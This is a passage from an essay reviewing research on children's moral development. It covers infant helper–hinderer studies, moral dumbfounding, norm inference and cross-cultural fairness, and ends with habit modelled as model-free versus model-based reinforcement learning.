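Infants had no clear preference when the shapes pushed an object without eyes, so they didn't seem to be responding merely to upward pushes. The researchers, quoted by Jason Goldman in *Scientific American*, stress that the infants were judging strangers who had done nothing to them. They regarded this impartiality as one component of genuine moral judgement. In 2010, Hamlin and colleagues reported that even three-month-olds looked longer at helpers than at hinderers.

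Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2012. In the original play, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and infants may have preferred the helper only because they associated it with the bouncing. When Scarf's group made the climber bounce after being pushed down instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point uphill, so the infants couldn't tell where it was trying to go. In later tests without bouncing, infants preferred the helper when the climber's eyes were fixed on the top of the hill, but not when the eyes rolled about.

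That is a fair answer to Scarf, but it means the preference depends on fine details of the display, so almost any failure to replicate can be blamed on those details. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tried to prevent this by getting Hamlin's advice on the procedure. They showed an animated version to infants aged 14 to 16 months, and 16 of the 32 reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance.

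### Thirty-seven laboratories

Hamlin then joined a much larger attempt, known as ManyBabies 4. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, under a preregistered plan. They included 567 of the infants in the analysis. After watching a film of the hill, 49.34 per cent of infants in the social condition preferred the helper. In the control condition, where the shapes pushed an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent preferred the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

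In 2007, 26 of 28 infants chose the helper over the hinderer. A preference close to that strong would have been obvious in a sample this size. The 451 exclusions are a lot, even for research with babies, but they could have hidden such a preference only if the excluded infants liked helpers far more than the others did, and there's no obvious reason why they would.

In a published correction (2025), Lucca and colleagues withdrew a finding that had seemed to offer nativists a little support. They had reported that infants who watched until they lost interest chose the helper, or the shape that pushed the object up, significantly more often than infants who hadn't (53.29 against 49.21 per cent). Perhaps the others hadn't taken in the story. But because of how the two conditions had been coded, the statistic described only infants who saw the inanimate object. Once this was fixed, the difference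 between the two groups of infants was not significant across the two conditions (b = 0.20, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.63), though the data were too weak to rule one out. The correction left the study's main conclusions unchanged.

### What survives of the infant evidence

ManyBabies 4 tested one display, and infants may still prefer helpers in others. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis prompted partly by that study's failure to find a preference, pooled 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers. It covered fairness and comforting as well as helping, and estimated that 64 per cent preferred the kinder character. In *Prosocial evaluation*, Alvin Tan (2024) separately analysed studies in which children had to reach or otherwise act, and estimated the preference at 58 per cent. Tan calculated that a study would need about 224 infants to detect a preference of that size reliably,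 far more than any study in that analysis had tested.

Both analyses found larger effects with live shows than with films, at least when infants had to reach, so the use of film may partly explain the result of ManyBabies 4. But *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* also found smaller effects in larger studies. That pattern is common in fields where small studies have exaggerated an effect, although the paper detected no publication bias. For the hill scenario, one large study with a registered plan deserves more weight than an average of small ones.

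More recent work has mostly used other displays. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants a film over Zoom in which a bear drops a ball, and one rabbit returns it but another runs off with it. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit. This shows that infants can tell the rabbits apart on film, but looking is weaker evidence of liking than reaching is, because people also stare at things that alarm them.

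The preference was also fragile. Woo and colleagues repeated the procedure with one rabbit that acted out of character in one of five scenes. When that scene came last, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more, and the planned analysis and a later one gave conflicting results on whether the group had a preference. When it came first, the infants showed no sign of a preference. Infants of this age apparently can't yet form a view of somebody who is usually kind.

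Even a solid preference for helpers might not be moral, because babies who reach for a helper may be picking out a loyal friend. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) showed 14- and 15-month-olds one character helping another up a hill with a boulder and a third character pushing them back down. In a new scene, the infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the former hinderer helped the same character than when the former helper did (20.9 seconds against 17.2). When a new character needed help, the infants' looking times did not depend on which of the two helped. The infants seem to have thought that the helper cared about that particular character, not that it was generally kind.

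Recordings of brain activity haven't settled the matter. Soleimani, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations*, showed infants of 6 and 12 months a cow puppet struggling to open a box while one cat helped and another got in the way. When the infants later saw pictures of the cats, a brain response linked to social perception was stronger for the hinderer, while a response linked to attention did not differ. But an earlier study with the hill found a stronger social response to the helper. Infants' brains may well respond differently to the two characters, but because the direction of the difference changed between studies, it is poor evidence about which one infants think better of.

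It is even harder to say how much of this is innate. Alvin Tan found no sign that the preference grows between three months and three years, and concluded that it must either be innate or develop in the first three months. But a baby can learn a lot in three months. A behaviourist could suggest that babies come to like anything that accompanies reaching a goal, because their own hunger has so often ended with getting what they wanted. Newborns have had less time to learn, and in 1976 Abraham Sagi and Martin Hoffman reported that babies about a day old cried more at the sound of another newborn crying than at a computer-made cry. This is better evidence for an innate contribution, but it supports only a readiness to be upset by distress. It doesn't show that the baby cares about the other newborn, let alone thinks anybody has done wrong.

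### Julie and Mark

The evidence that moral judgements lack reasons comes from adults. In 2000, Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy told 30 American undergraduates a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students condemned the siblings and gave reasons, such as the danger of a deformed baby. When the interviewer argued that the story ruled this out, many students gave up their reasons but kept their judgement. Some said they just knew it was wrong and couldn't explain why.

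Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. It became one of the most famous findings in moral psychology, though it came from a small study that no journal published. Haidt's notes on his publications describe a later study with Matthew Hersh, in which conservatives were more often dumbfounded than liberals about sexual issues. The gap was widest for homosexuality, then a political controversy in America, and much narrower for incest. This fits the view that culture shapes which acts people condemn without being able to say why.

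Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman suggested in 2015 that the students had good reasons and the interviewer had refused to accept them. When they asked people whether they believed that Julie and Mark would come to no harm, many did not. That doubt is sensible, because you can infer little about the next ten years from one pleasant night. A lucky outcome also doesn't make an act all right. People blame a drunk driver for the risk he took even if he gets home without hurting anyone. Once Royzman's group set aside participants who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that incest breaks a moral rule worth keeping for its own sake, hardly anyone still looked dumbfounded.

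Dumbfounding happens, but much less often than its fame suggests. Cillian McHugh and colleagues repeated the interview in 2017 with clearer measures. Participants admitted that they had no reason in 17 per cent of cases, and in another 9 per cent they only repeated that the act was wrong. In computer versions, 20 per cent of a student sample and 16 per cent of an online sample admitted to having no reason.

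McHugh's group also questioned Royzman's method, because people who agree with a reason they are offered may be rationalizing, as Haidt says. In 2020, the group counted a reason only if participants had also mentioned it themselves, and in two of the three studies it checked whether they applied the harm reason consistently to other cases. Few participants met this standard, and dumbfounding reappeared. But the standard is so demanding that Burnyeat's learner would fail it. Most people who speak grammatically would fail a similar test of grammar, because they can't state the rules. Royzman's method probably misses some dumbfounding, while McHugh's probably overestimates it.

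McHugh and colleagues have since found dumbfounding in samples from China, India and the Middle East and North Africa, but these were adults too. Dumbfounding would be difficult to study in young children, who often can't explain even judgements with obvious grounds. Most of the children in Turiel's interviews weren't dumbfounded about hitting, because they could say that it hurts. Haidt can reply that they had learned to say this, but their answer at least matches how children's judgements change when hitting doesn't hurt.

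### Do quick judgements ignore reasons?

There is good evidence that moral judgement can be fast. Soleimani and colleagues cite work in which adults recognized moral offences within about a tenth of a second. But a person who instantly sees that a man has pushed someone over has already taken in who did what to whom, and a slower judge would consider those facts too.

A better test is whether feelings unrelated to the case can change the judgement. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized students to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. Students judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word, and a few condemned a student representative who had only chosen interesting topics for discussion. But irrelevant disgust usually has little effect. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 such studies in 2015 and found that disgust made moral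 judgements only about a tenth of a standard deviation harsher, and that even this difference disappeared once they corrected for unpublished results.

Good arguments can change even the judgement about incest. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene told people about Julie and Mark and gave them either a strong or a weak argument for tolerating what the siblings had done. The strong argument produced more tolerance than the weak one among people who had to wait two minutes before answering, but not among those who answered at once. Even if the strong argument worked by giving people a new intuition, as Haidt could say, intuitions that change with good arguments but not with bad ones respond to reasons, given a little time. Fine adds, in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, that reasoning can become automatic with use, so a quick judgement may result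 from earlier thought.

There is some evidence that babies' preferences also depend on intentions. In 2013, Hamlin reported that eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that had tried to help and failed to one that had tried to hinder and failed, whereas five-month-olds did not. If this holds up, infants begin to consider intentions several years before Piaget thought they could, and long before they can give reasons. But the samples were small and came from the same laboratory as the hill experiment, so the finding needs to be tested on the scale of ManyBabies 4.

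## How children infer the rules of their group

Babies aren't born knowing whether to take their shoes off indoors or how many sweets to give a stranger. Children learn such rules fast, often without anyone rewarding, punishing or explaining anything. The girl who stopped hitting her brother may have noticed that nobody at nursery hits and concluded that hitting isn't done. If so, she used evidence to work out what the rule is without asking whether it is a good one, which is neither conditioning nor moral reasoning.

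### A puppet that plays the game wrong

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught German two- and three-year-olds unfamiliar games. In one, called daxing, an adult used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She also got the block into the gutter by tilting the board, but treated this as a mistake. After the child's turn, a puppet called Max arrived, announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In a control version, the adult showed both methods as equally good and gave the game no name. Max then said only that he would show the child something before tilting the board.

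The first study had 24 children of each age, and each child saw two games in each version. Three-year-olds corrected Max in the language of rules ("It does not go like this!") in roughly half of the games he got wrong, and rarely did so in the control version. Two-year-olds seldom talked about rules. But the researchers also counted plain orders such as "Take the stick!", and by that broader measure two-year-olds too objected more when Max got the game wrong than in the control version.

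In the second study, every child learned the game. Max announced either that he would dax or that he would rather build, and then did the same thing in both cases, such as building with the blocks. The three-year-olds, a new group of 24, protested much more when he had said he would dax, and 24 two-year-olds who played simpler games showed the same pattern more weakly. Conditioning doesn't explain this well. If learning the game had made the children uneasy about building, they should have been uneasy whatever Max had announced.

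### Other reasons to object

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, doubt that these protests are good evidence that children understand norms. The children may be standing in for the adult whose instructions Max has ignored, or trying to help a puppet who can't manage the game. They may also just find it odd that he says one thing and does another.

To test the last idea, Brandl and colleagues acted out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five. A father explained the traffic lights to his children, and one of them said she would cross the road. When she crossed on red, only five of the 37 (14 per cent) said anything. When the light was green but she walked across the yard instead of the road, 15 (41 per cent) said something. When the researchers acted out daxing in the same way for 32 children, 47 per cent objected in the language of rules,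 so the toy figures weren't what kept the children quiet about the red light.

A mismatch between words and actions evidently bothers children, but it can't explain all their protests. Brandl and colleagues list several experiments in which children protested when the puppet's announcement and action did not conflict. Deference to the adult can't explain everything either, because three- and five-year-olds also objected when newcomers broke rules the children had made up themselves. Perhaps the children let the figure cross on red because her father had just told her the rule, but corrected Max because he seemed not to know how to dax. If so, some of what looks like enforcement is really teaching, though a child who teaches Max still thinks there is a right way to play.

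*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a different objection, that the rules defining a game are not social norms. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but hasn't wronged anybody. So daxing by itself is weak evidence about morality. But young children also protest about harm. Brandl and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Vaish's group in which three-year-olds objected more when a puppet tore up an absent puppet's drawing than when it tore up a blank sheet. In two studies with 224 children, Hardecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that three- and five-year-olds protested against both moral offences and breaches of game rules.

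Children also seem to apply moral rules to more people than conventional rules. In a 2012 experiment, three-year-olds objected to harm whoever caused it, but enforced the rules of a game mainly on members of their own group. Surprise at an unexpected action doesn't easily explain this difference, since an outsider's mistake looks the same as an insider's.

### One odd act

Max's audience had an adult to tell them which way was wrong, but the three-year-olds in Schmidt and colleagues' *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) did not. They happened to see a stranger take some junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. When someone else later used the junk differently, the children protested, even though the stranger had not taught them anything or mentioned a rule. They did not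 assume a rule if the stranger had seemed to act by accident. Schmidt's group calls children of this age "promiscuous normativists", meaning that they see rules everywhere.

An earlier experiment by Rakoczy, Schmidt and Tomasello suggests that children are a little more careful than this. They protested more when the adult seemed to recognize the objects and know what to do with them than when she seemed to be making something up. The two results are hard to reconcile, because nobody has an established custom for broken snail shells. Perhaps children in the earlier experiment protested less when the adult said "Huh, what's that?" because it suggested that she didn't know what she was doing.

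In *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) think this readiness to assume rules also explains why children who see an adult tap a box for no reason before opening it often copy the tap. Children skip the tap if the aim is to be efficient, but may protest when someone else skips it in what they take to be a customary procedure. Children also turn facts about groups into rules. In 2017, Steven Roberts and colleagues told children aged 4 to 13 about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who ate different berries. The children disapproved of a Hibble who ate Glerk berries, though the older ones disapproved less.

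Most of what adults do with plates, tools and greetings is customary, so a child who assumes they are following a custom will usually be right, and an adult's wording can show her when she is wrong. In an experiment in Li (2022), *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, children aged three and a half helped set up a tea party. They were more likely to copy someone who said "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of plate" than someone who said she felt like using a particular cup that day.

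### How far a rule extends

Once a child thinks there is a rule, she has to work out what it covers. Shaun Nichols, who had earlier traced the difference between morality and convention to feeling, now thinks people do this by a kind of statistical reasoning. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, relies on the size principle, which other psychologists had used to explain how children learn words. If a narrow rule and a broad rule both fit the examples so far, the narrow one becomes more probable with each further example that fits both, because if the broad rule were the real one, some of the examples would probably have fallen outside the narrow one.

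Suppose a girl at nursery is trying to work out a rule about sand on the floor. A narrow rule would forbid only putting it there, which covers four kinds of act, such as tipping and throwing. A broad rule would also forbid leaving it there, which adds eight more kinds, such as walking past a spill and not telling anyone. She sees the teacher object to three violations, and in each one somebody has put sand on the floor.

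If each kind of violation is equally likely to come up, any particular one has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the broad rule. For several violations, she multiplies. If she thought at first that the two rules were equally likely, her opinion should change like this:

| Violations seen | Likelihood under the narrow rule | Likelihood under the broad rule | Probability of the narrow rule |
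|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/144 | 9/10 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/1,728 | 27/28 |

The last figure is 1/64 divided by the sum of 1/64 and 1/1,728. After three examples, she is therefore about 96 per cent sure that the teacher minds only about putting sand on the floor. A single telling-off for ignoring a spill would rule that out. Her starting point matters too. If she had originally given the narrow rule only a 10 per cent chance, she would now be 75 per cent sure of it.

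The calculation assumes that the teacher's objections are a fair sample of everything the rule forbids. If the teacher cares equally about spills that children ignore but seldom notices who ignored them, the girl will be confident in the wrong rule. If she had instead picked three acts herself and asked whether each was forbidden, three answers of "yes" would not have helped her choose between the two rules, because both forbid all three acts.

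### Whether people learn this way

Adults seem to generalize roughly as the size principle predicts. *Learning social rules (2016)*, a blog post about the experiments, explains that people saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. If the samples all involved someone causing an outcome, people extended the rule to other ways of causing it, but not to failing to prevent it.

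Moral philosophers have long asked why people usually think it worse to do harm than to allow it. Some psychologists suspect that the distinction is innate, part of a moral grammar like the grammar that Noam Chomsky thinks underlies language. Nichols argues that children could instead learn it from what adults object to, since parents scold them far more often for what they do than for what they let happen.

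Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that after a single example, people thought a rule forbade causing an outcome but not allowing it. They suggest that people have this bias because they have learned from experience what rules are usually like, though an innate bias would also explain the finding. In their test, participants who first learned three rules against allowing something were more inclined to think the next rule also forbade allowing the outcome. This shows that experience can shift the bias, but not that people learned it in the first place.

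The participants in these experiments were adults solving something like a puzzle. There is less evidence from children. In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum found that preschoolers who heard a new word for one Dalmatian often applied it to other dogs, but those who heard it for three Dalmatians mostly kept it for Dalmatians. Simple conditioning does not explain why more examples would make a child generalize less. But the study tested words, and children may treat rules differently.

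Researchers have also tested how 120 children aged five to eight decide whom a rule applies to. The children saw people from unfamiliar groups break a new rule. If the rule applied to everyone, violators should come from both groups, so when they all come from one group, it is reasonable to suspect that the rule is only for that group. Seven- and eight-year-olds used this evidence, but five- and six-year-olds tended to think the rule applied to everybody regardless. The statistical account therefore has the least support for the youngest children, who are the most interesting for the dispute about conditioning.

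### Fairness in different societies

If children infer the rules around them, those who grow up among different rules should come to behave differently. In 2015, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided sweets between two children, and one of them could accept the division or reject it, in which case neither got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries rejected offers that gave them one sweet and the other child four. Older children also tended to reject getting four when the other child got one, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States.

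A child who refuses to get less than somebody else may just be envious. Refusing to get more is better evidence of a norm of equality, and this is where the societies in Blake's experiment differed. But the experiment did not show whether local norms caused the difference.

In 2020, Bailey House and colleagues studied norms directly in eight societies. Children chose whether to take one treat and give one to another child, or to take two and leave the other child with none. Some first watched an adult explain that one of these choices was right and the other wrong. During middle childhood, children became more responsive to such messages in much the same way everywhere, and their choices began to differ between societies. Among adults, what people in a society judged to be right predicted how generously its members chose.

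Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes a 2026 study led by Dorsa Amir with more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and Shuar communities in Ecuador. The children could win or lose sweets in four games about fairness, trust, forgiveness and honesty. The researchers also asked children and adults what people ought to do. Younger children mostly did what got them the most sweets. From about eight, children's choices moved towards what adults in their own community thought right, especially in the games about fairness and trust.

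Asking people about their norms changed how the results could be interpreted. Shuar children concentrated on getting the most out of the sweets available, which fits adults' disapproval of waste, though it might seem selfish. Sweets can be scarce, as other things are in some Shuar communities, and a child who turns down an unequal offer in a game like Blake's is throwing food away.

A behaviourist can explain this gradual drift too, since communities presumably reward what they approve of. But the rewards would have to work quickly to explain why a few sentences from an adult changed what House's children did. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes an even smaller prompt, which only reminded children of a norm they already knew. German children aged six to nine were more likely to share when an experimenter told them to share as they thought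 they ought to than when she told them to share as they wished.

Children know a norm before they follow it when that means giving something up. In 2013, Craig Smith, Blake and Paul Harris reported that children from three to eight said they should share stickers equally, but the younger ones kept most of the stickers. In Amir's study, children likewise knew that they should be honest before they were reliably honest. Three-year-olds who correct Max are enforcing a rule that doesn't require them to give anything up.

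### Who deserves help

In Amir's games, children became less self-interested as they grew up. But *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) argues that children's views about whom people must help sometimes narrow with age. The philosopher Peter Singer tells the opposite story about human history, in which people first care about their families and then, by reasoning, extend their concern to strangers and animals.

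In one study that Marshall and colleagues review, children aged five to ten in five countries heard about a child who had fallen over or was hungry. Younger children everywhere thought a bystander had to help, whether a parent, a friend or a stranger. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only parents had to. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought friends and strangers had to help, and in Uganda they were even surer of it than younger children.

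American children aged five to nine also cared less than adults about how far away the bystander was. The younger children explained that the person's need was serious ("She might have broken her leg"), while the older ones tended to say that people can choose what they want to do. When choosing between people and dogs, children of the same ages tended to save two dogs over one person, while adults saved one person over a hundred dogs.

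A tendency among five-year-olds to say yes whenever they are asked whether somebody has to help wouldn't explain the findings about dogs, or why the younger children gave sensible reasons. A more important limitation is that the children only judged what people should do, and it is easier to say that a stranger must help than to give away one's own sweets. Marshall and colleagues consider the evidence on behaviour too mixed to settle whether children's concern narrows, and they cite studies in which children give more to strangers as they grow older.

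Rule learning could explain the narrowing. A girl in Chicago hears adults insist that she help her brother, but seldom hears them scold anyone for ignoring a stranger. By the size principle, she should gradually conclude that the duty covers only people close to her. Marshall and colleagues also suggest that older children better understand the sacrifices involved in helping. Both explanations could be true, but those sacrifices are similar enough everywhere that they can't easily explain why Ugandan children moved in the opposite direction.

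If this is right, good statistical learning can make a child's morality worse. The older American children have learned their society's rule more accurately than the five-year-olds, but it isn't obvious that they have learned anything about whether an injured stranger deserves help.

### Knowing the rule and seeing the point

A child who has worked out that daxing requires a bat knows a rule but no reason for it, and there may not be one. With hitting, she can infer a reason too. Suppose her teacher objects to hitting, pushing and tearing up somebody's drawing. A rule against upsetting people covers all three and is much narrower than a rule against anything that annoys teachers, so the size principle favours it. She can then apply it to acts she has never seen, and could even approve of hitting the strange animals in Zelazo's study, because they enjoyed being hit.

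The new-cases test is therefore less decisive than it seemed. It can identify a child who extends a norm only to acts that look alike, but not one who has learned that adults object to whatever makes people cry. She might treat the crying as a sign that adults forbid the act, rather than as a reason to stop.

The permission test should be harder for a child who learned the rule against hitting from adults' objections, because a teacher's permission is new evidence about the rule and she ought to take it seriously. Nichols could reply that she has seen so many adults object to hitting that one teacher can't outweigh them. *Rational learners and metaethics*, by Ayars and Nichols, reports experiments in which people treated widespread agreement about a moral claim as evidence that it was true everywhere. But a four-year-old has probably never seen anyone come to nursery in pyjamas either, and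 she usually accepts that a teacher can allow it. Agreement alone doesn't explain why she treats the two rules differently, so she must be using something else, most likely the fact that hitting hurts.

Children also reject rules that they understand. In *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial but not selfish sharing norms*, one puppet suggested sharing half and another suggested sharing nothing. Five-year-olds rejected the selfish proposal more often than the generous one, and enforced only the generous one. Three-year-olds did neither. By five, children don't accept every rule someone proposes, though they may have rejected this one because it conflicted with a sharing rule they had already learned.

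Arguing seems to help children look past what people usually do, perhaps because custom alone doesn't justify a choice. In another of Li's experiments, children aged four to five and a half discussed with a puppet how to divide things between people. They were more likely to decide fairly if the puppet disagreed with them or asked them to justify their choices.

A few children reject a practice their own family follows. In 2010, Karen Hussar and Paul Harris interviewed children aged six to ten who had become vegetarians in families that ate meat. The children gave animal suffering as their main reason, though they did not condemn other people for eating meat. They may have learned from adults that hurting animals is wrong and then noticed that eating meat conflicted with that rule. But they had also seen their family eat meat and could infer that it was allowed. They could not have worked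 out which of the two rules to give up just by inferring rules from what people do.

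## What the studies say about habituation

Children who become vegetarians in families that eat meat have given up a well-practised habit for a reason, which is hard to explain if habituation is only conditioning. But few children do this, and the evidence about other children is uneven. The table compares each of the seven bodies of research against the four tests.

| Research | Ages | What researchers changed or watched | Unobserved | New cases | Revision | Permission | Strength |
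|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden toys | 3 to 10 | Punishments, threats, reasons | Mostly kept the rule | Similar toys; honesty after a mild threat | No test | Unclear | Controlled, but small and old |
| Discipline at home | 1 to 13 | Force, explanation, warmth | Better in willing children | Little evidence | No test | No test | Large samples, unclear causes |
| Kindness | 6 months to teens | Rewards, praise, choice, practice | Toddlers helped unseen | Costly giving carried over to a new puppet | No test | No test | Controlled, few replications |
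| Examples and stages | 3 to 36 | Adults' answers; reasoning over 20 years | Knowing rules predicted little | New judgements carried over to new stories | No test | Stage 1 predicts failure | Good for examples and early stages |
| Morality and convention | 2½ to teens | Rules, authorities, places | No test | Passed with unfamiliar acts | Passed when hitting gave pleasure | Most passed for harm | Many studies, mostly of judgement |
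| Intuition | Birth to adulthood | Helpers and hinderers; harmless offences | No test | Infants didn't expect helpers to help others | Adults mixed | No test | Weak for infants, mixed for adults |
| Group rules | 2 to 15 | New games, customs, local norms | No test | Older children worked out whom a rule covers | Fewer protests once a puppet wasn't playing | Unclear | Good for protest, thin for statistical learning |

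The revision test separates conditioning from understanding better than the other tests do, but researchers have hardly used it on children. The children who passed it most clearly said it was all right to hit an animal that enjoyed being hit, but those animals were imaginary. None of the experimenters gave a child a rule and a reason for it, showed her that the reason no longer held, and watched what she did next.

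Studies using quite different methods found that when adults use more pressure than they need, less of the good behaviour survives once the pressure stops. Freedman found this with severe threats, and Warneken and Tomasello with cubes given as rewards for helping. Parke and Walters found that intense punishment worked better, but they measured whether it stopped boys from touching the toys soon afterwards, while Freedman retested only boys who had already resisted. An adult may need some force to stop a child at all, but using more than that may make the child less likely to behave well later.

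Other findings seem to conflict only because some studies measured what people do and others measured what they think or feel. Preschoolers say that everyone should get the same number of stickers, then keep most of them. Psychopathic offenders can tell moral from conventional offences but apparently feel little about either. Turiel's interviews can't refute a behaviourist's account of why a girl doesn't hit, because they recorded children's judgments rather than their behaviour. For the opposite reason, the forbidden-toy experiments can't show that she has no opinion about hitting. Virtue in Aristotle's sense requires action, thought and feeling, and none of these studies measured all three in the same children.

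The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris doubt that people have reliable characters, partly because Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren behaved so differently from one test to the next. Croom (2015), in *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge*, replies that they looked at the wrong figures. Single tests predicted each other only weakly, but a child's total score on the tests of helpfulness correlated .61 with her reputation among teachers and classmates. This correlation doesn't fully answer Harman, because it compares conduct with reputation rather than conduct across situations, but it does suggest that other people had noticed something stable in the children. Most of the children were in the fifth to eighth grades, and Aristotle wouldn't have expected their characters to be settled yet.

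### Peters's paradox

Habituation might also work too well, because a child who has learned to act from habit may never ask whether her habits are good. But children must behave decently long before they can follow much of an argument, so, as Peters (1974) put it in *Reason and Habit*, they have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". He called this the paradox of moral education. Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, points out that it is a practical difficulty for anyone who agrees with Aristotle, not a logical paradox. Peters thought it was ultimately a question about how children develop.

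Harðarson finds an answer in John Locke, who thought that children need the habit of waiting. In Locke's view, people act on whatever makes them most uneasy at the moment, but they can learn to hold off and consider whether the act is a good idea. Considering it can produce a new uneasiness strong enough to change what they do. A child who always gets what she wants at once never has time to do this. Locke also wanted parents to make children sensitive to praise and shame, as a basis for teaching them true morality later.

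Some evidence supports Locke's view of waiting. Children who had practised waiting held out longer with forbidden toys, and adults judging the Julie and Mark case were swayed by the better argument only if they had to wait before answering. So practice can help people wait longer, and waiting can make them more responsive to a good argument, though nobody has shown both effects in the same people.

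Vigani, who blames the paradox on the idea that habituation is drill, describes how parents teach a child to say "please" and "thank you". They start by saying the words themselves, often before the child can talk. Later they correct her, then only prompt her ("What do you say?"), and eventually a raised eyebrow is enough. The prompt leaves the child to work out what she has forgotten. Vigani thinks parents shouldn't reward thanks with stickers, as they often do for using the potty, because they want more than the right words.

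However, therapists who use conditioning use the same method, prompting a response and then gradually fading the prompt. Vigani accepts that mindless conditioning could produce the same polite words, so the words alone don't show which process produced them. A parent could learn more by watching whether the child thanks someone who has done her a favour without handing her anything, such as a neighbour who held a door.

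The paradox is much weaker if children reason while they are still acquiring habits, and many do by three or four. Most preschoolers think hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. By five, children reject a proposal to share nothing. So four-year-olds already have views about good behaviour when their parents drill them in it.

Aristotle says in the *Politics* that people often act against habit when reason persuades them to. Randall Curren, a philosopher of education, worries that reason can't persuade someone about something she fails to notice, and that her upbringing may have taught her not to notice it. The older American children who thought a stranger needn't help an injured child may be an example. They could reason well, but gave the child's need less weight than younger children did. Curren looks for a solution in self-determination theory, Deci and Ryan's account of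 motivation. The theory may explain why people would want to improve, but it is less clear how wanting to improve would show them what they had missed.

None of these studies compared the later reasoning of children whose parents had drilled them with that of children whose parents hadn't. Peters's main fear, that early drill weakens later thought, remains largely untested.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

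Psychologists now have a more precise way to describe acting from habit regardless of reasons. It comes from computer science research on reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards and punishments. A model-free learner stores a value for each act in each situation, based on what followed it in the past, and chooses the act with the highest value. A model-based learner uses what it knows about causes and effects to predict the outcome of each act, and evaluates that outcome at the time of choosing.

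Suppose a boy gets a scolding every time he touches a fragile toy. Let V be the value he stores for touching it, which starts at 0, and let r be what follows, with a scolding counting as −1. After each touch, V moves a fifth of the way towards r:

V ← V + 0.2(r − V)

The first scolding takes V from 0 to −0.2. The second closes a fifth of the remaining 0.8 gap to −1, taking V to −0.36. Three more take it to about −0.49, −0.59 and −0.67.

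Now he sees the toy fall off a table and learns that it is unbreakable. V stays at −0.67, because the formula updates V only when he touches the toy. If the unease keeps him away, V will never change. Even if he touches the toy and nobody minds (r = 0), V shrinks by only a fifth each time, so he needs nine such touches to bring it within 0.1 of zero.

A model-based boy could start out equally reluctant. Suppose he values playing with the toy at 0.2 and breaking it at −1, and thinks that touching it has a 90 per cent chance of breaking it. Touching it then has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.9, or −0.7. When he learns that it can't break, the 0.9 drops to zero and the value of touching it immediately rises to 0.2.

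Rats can learn in both ways. Cushman (2013) describes experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The researchers then fed them until they were full and returned them to the lever. Under some conditions the rats kept pressing it even though they were no longer hungry, but under others they didn't, as if they knew the lever was for getting food.

A model-based boy can predict the outcomes of his actions without caring about the right ones. For example, he might care only about being scolded. The table shows how three boys should react to two pieces of news.

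| What the boy has learned | The toy can't break | His father says he may touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Touching it feels bad | Still avoids it | Still avoids it at first |
| Touching it gets him into trouble | Avoids it, unless he thinks the ban has lapsed | Touches it |
| Touching it may break something another person needs | Touches it | Still avoids it |

The revision test therefore shows whether a child is predicting outcomes, and the permission test helps show which outcomes the child cares about. A model-free learner who had learned to treat the words "you may" as a safety signal would still fail the revision test.

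### Habits in moral judgement

Cushman thinks both kinds of learning contribute to adults' moral judgements. He and his colleagues asked people to perform pretend harms, such as hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. The participants knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar harmless movements. Cushman infers that the act itself had acquired a negative value. The participants' physical reactions failed the revision test even though their beliefs passed it. Likewise, a child who still feels uneasy about drumming after her grandmother has gone out may understand that it is all right.

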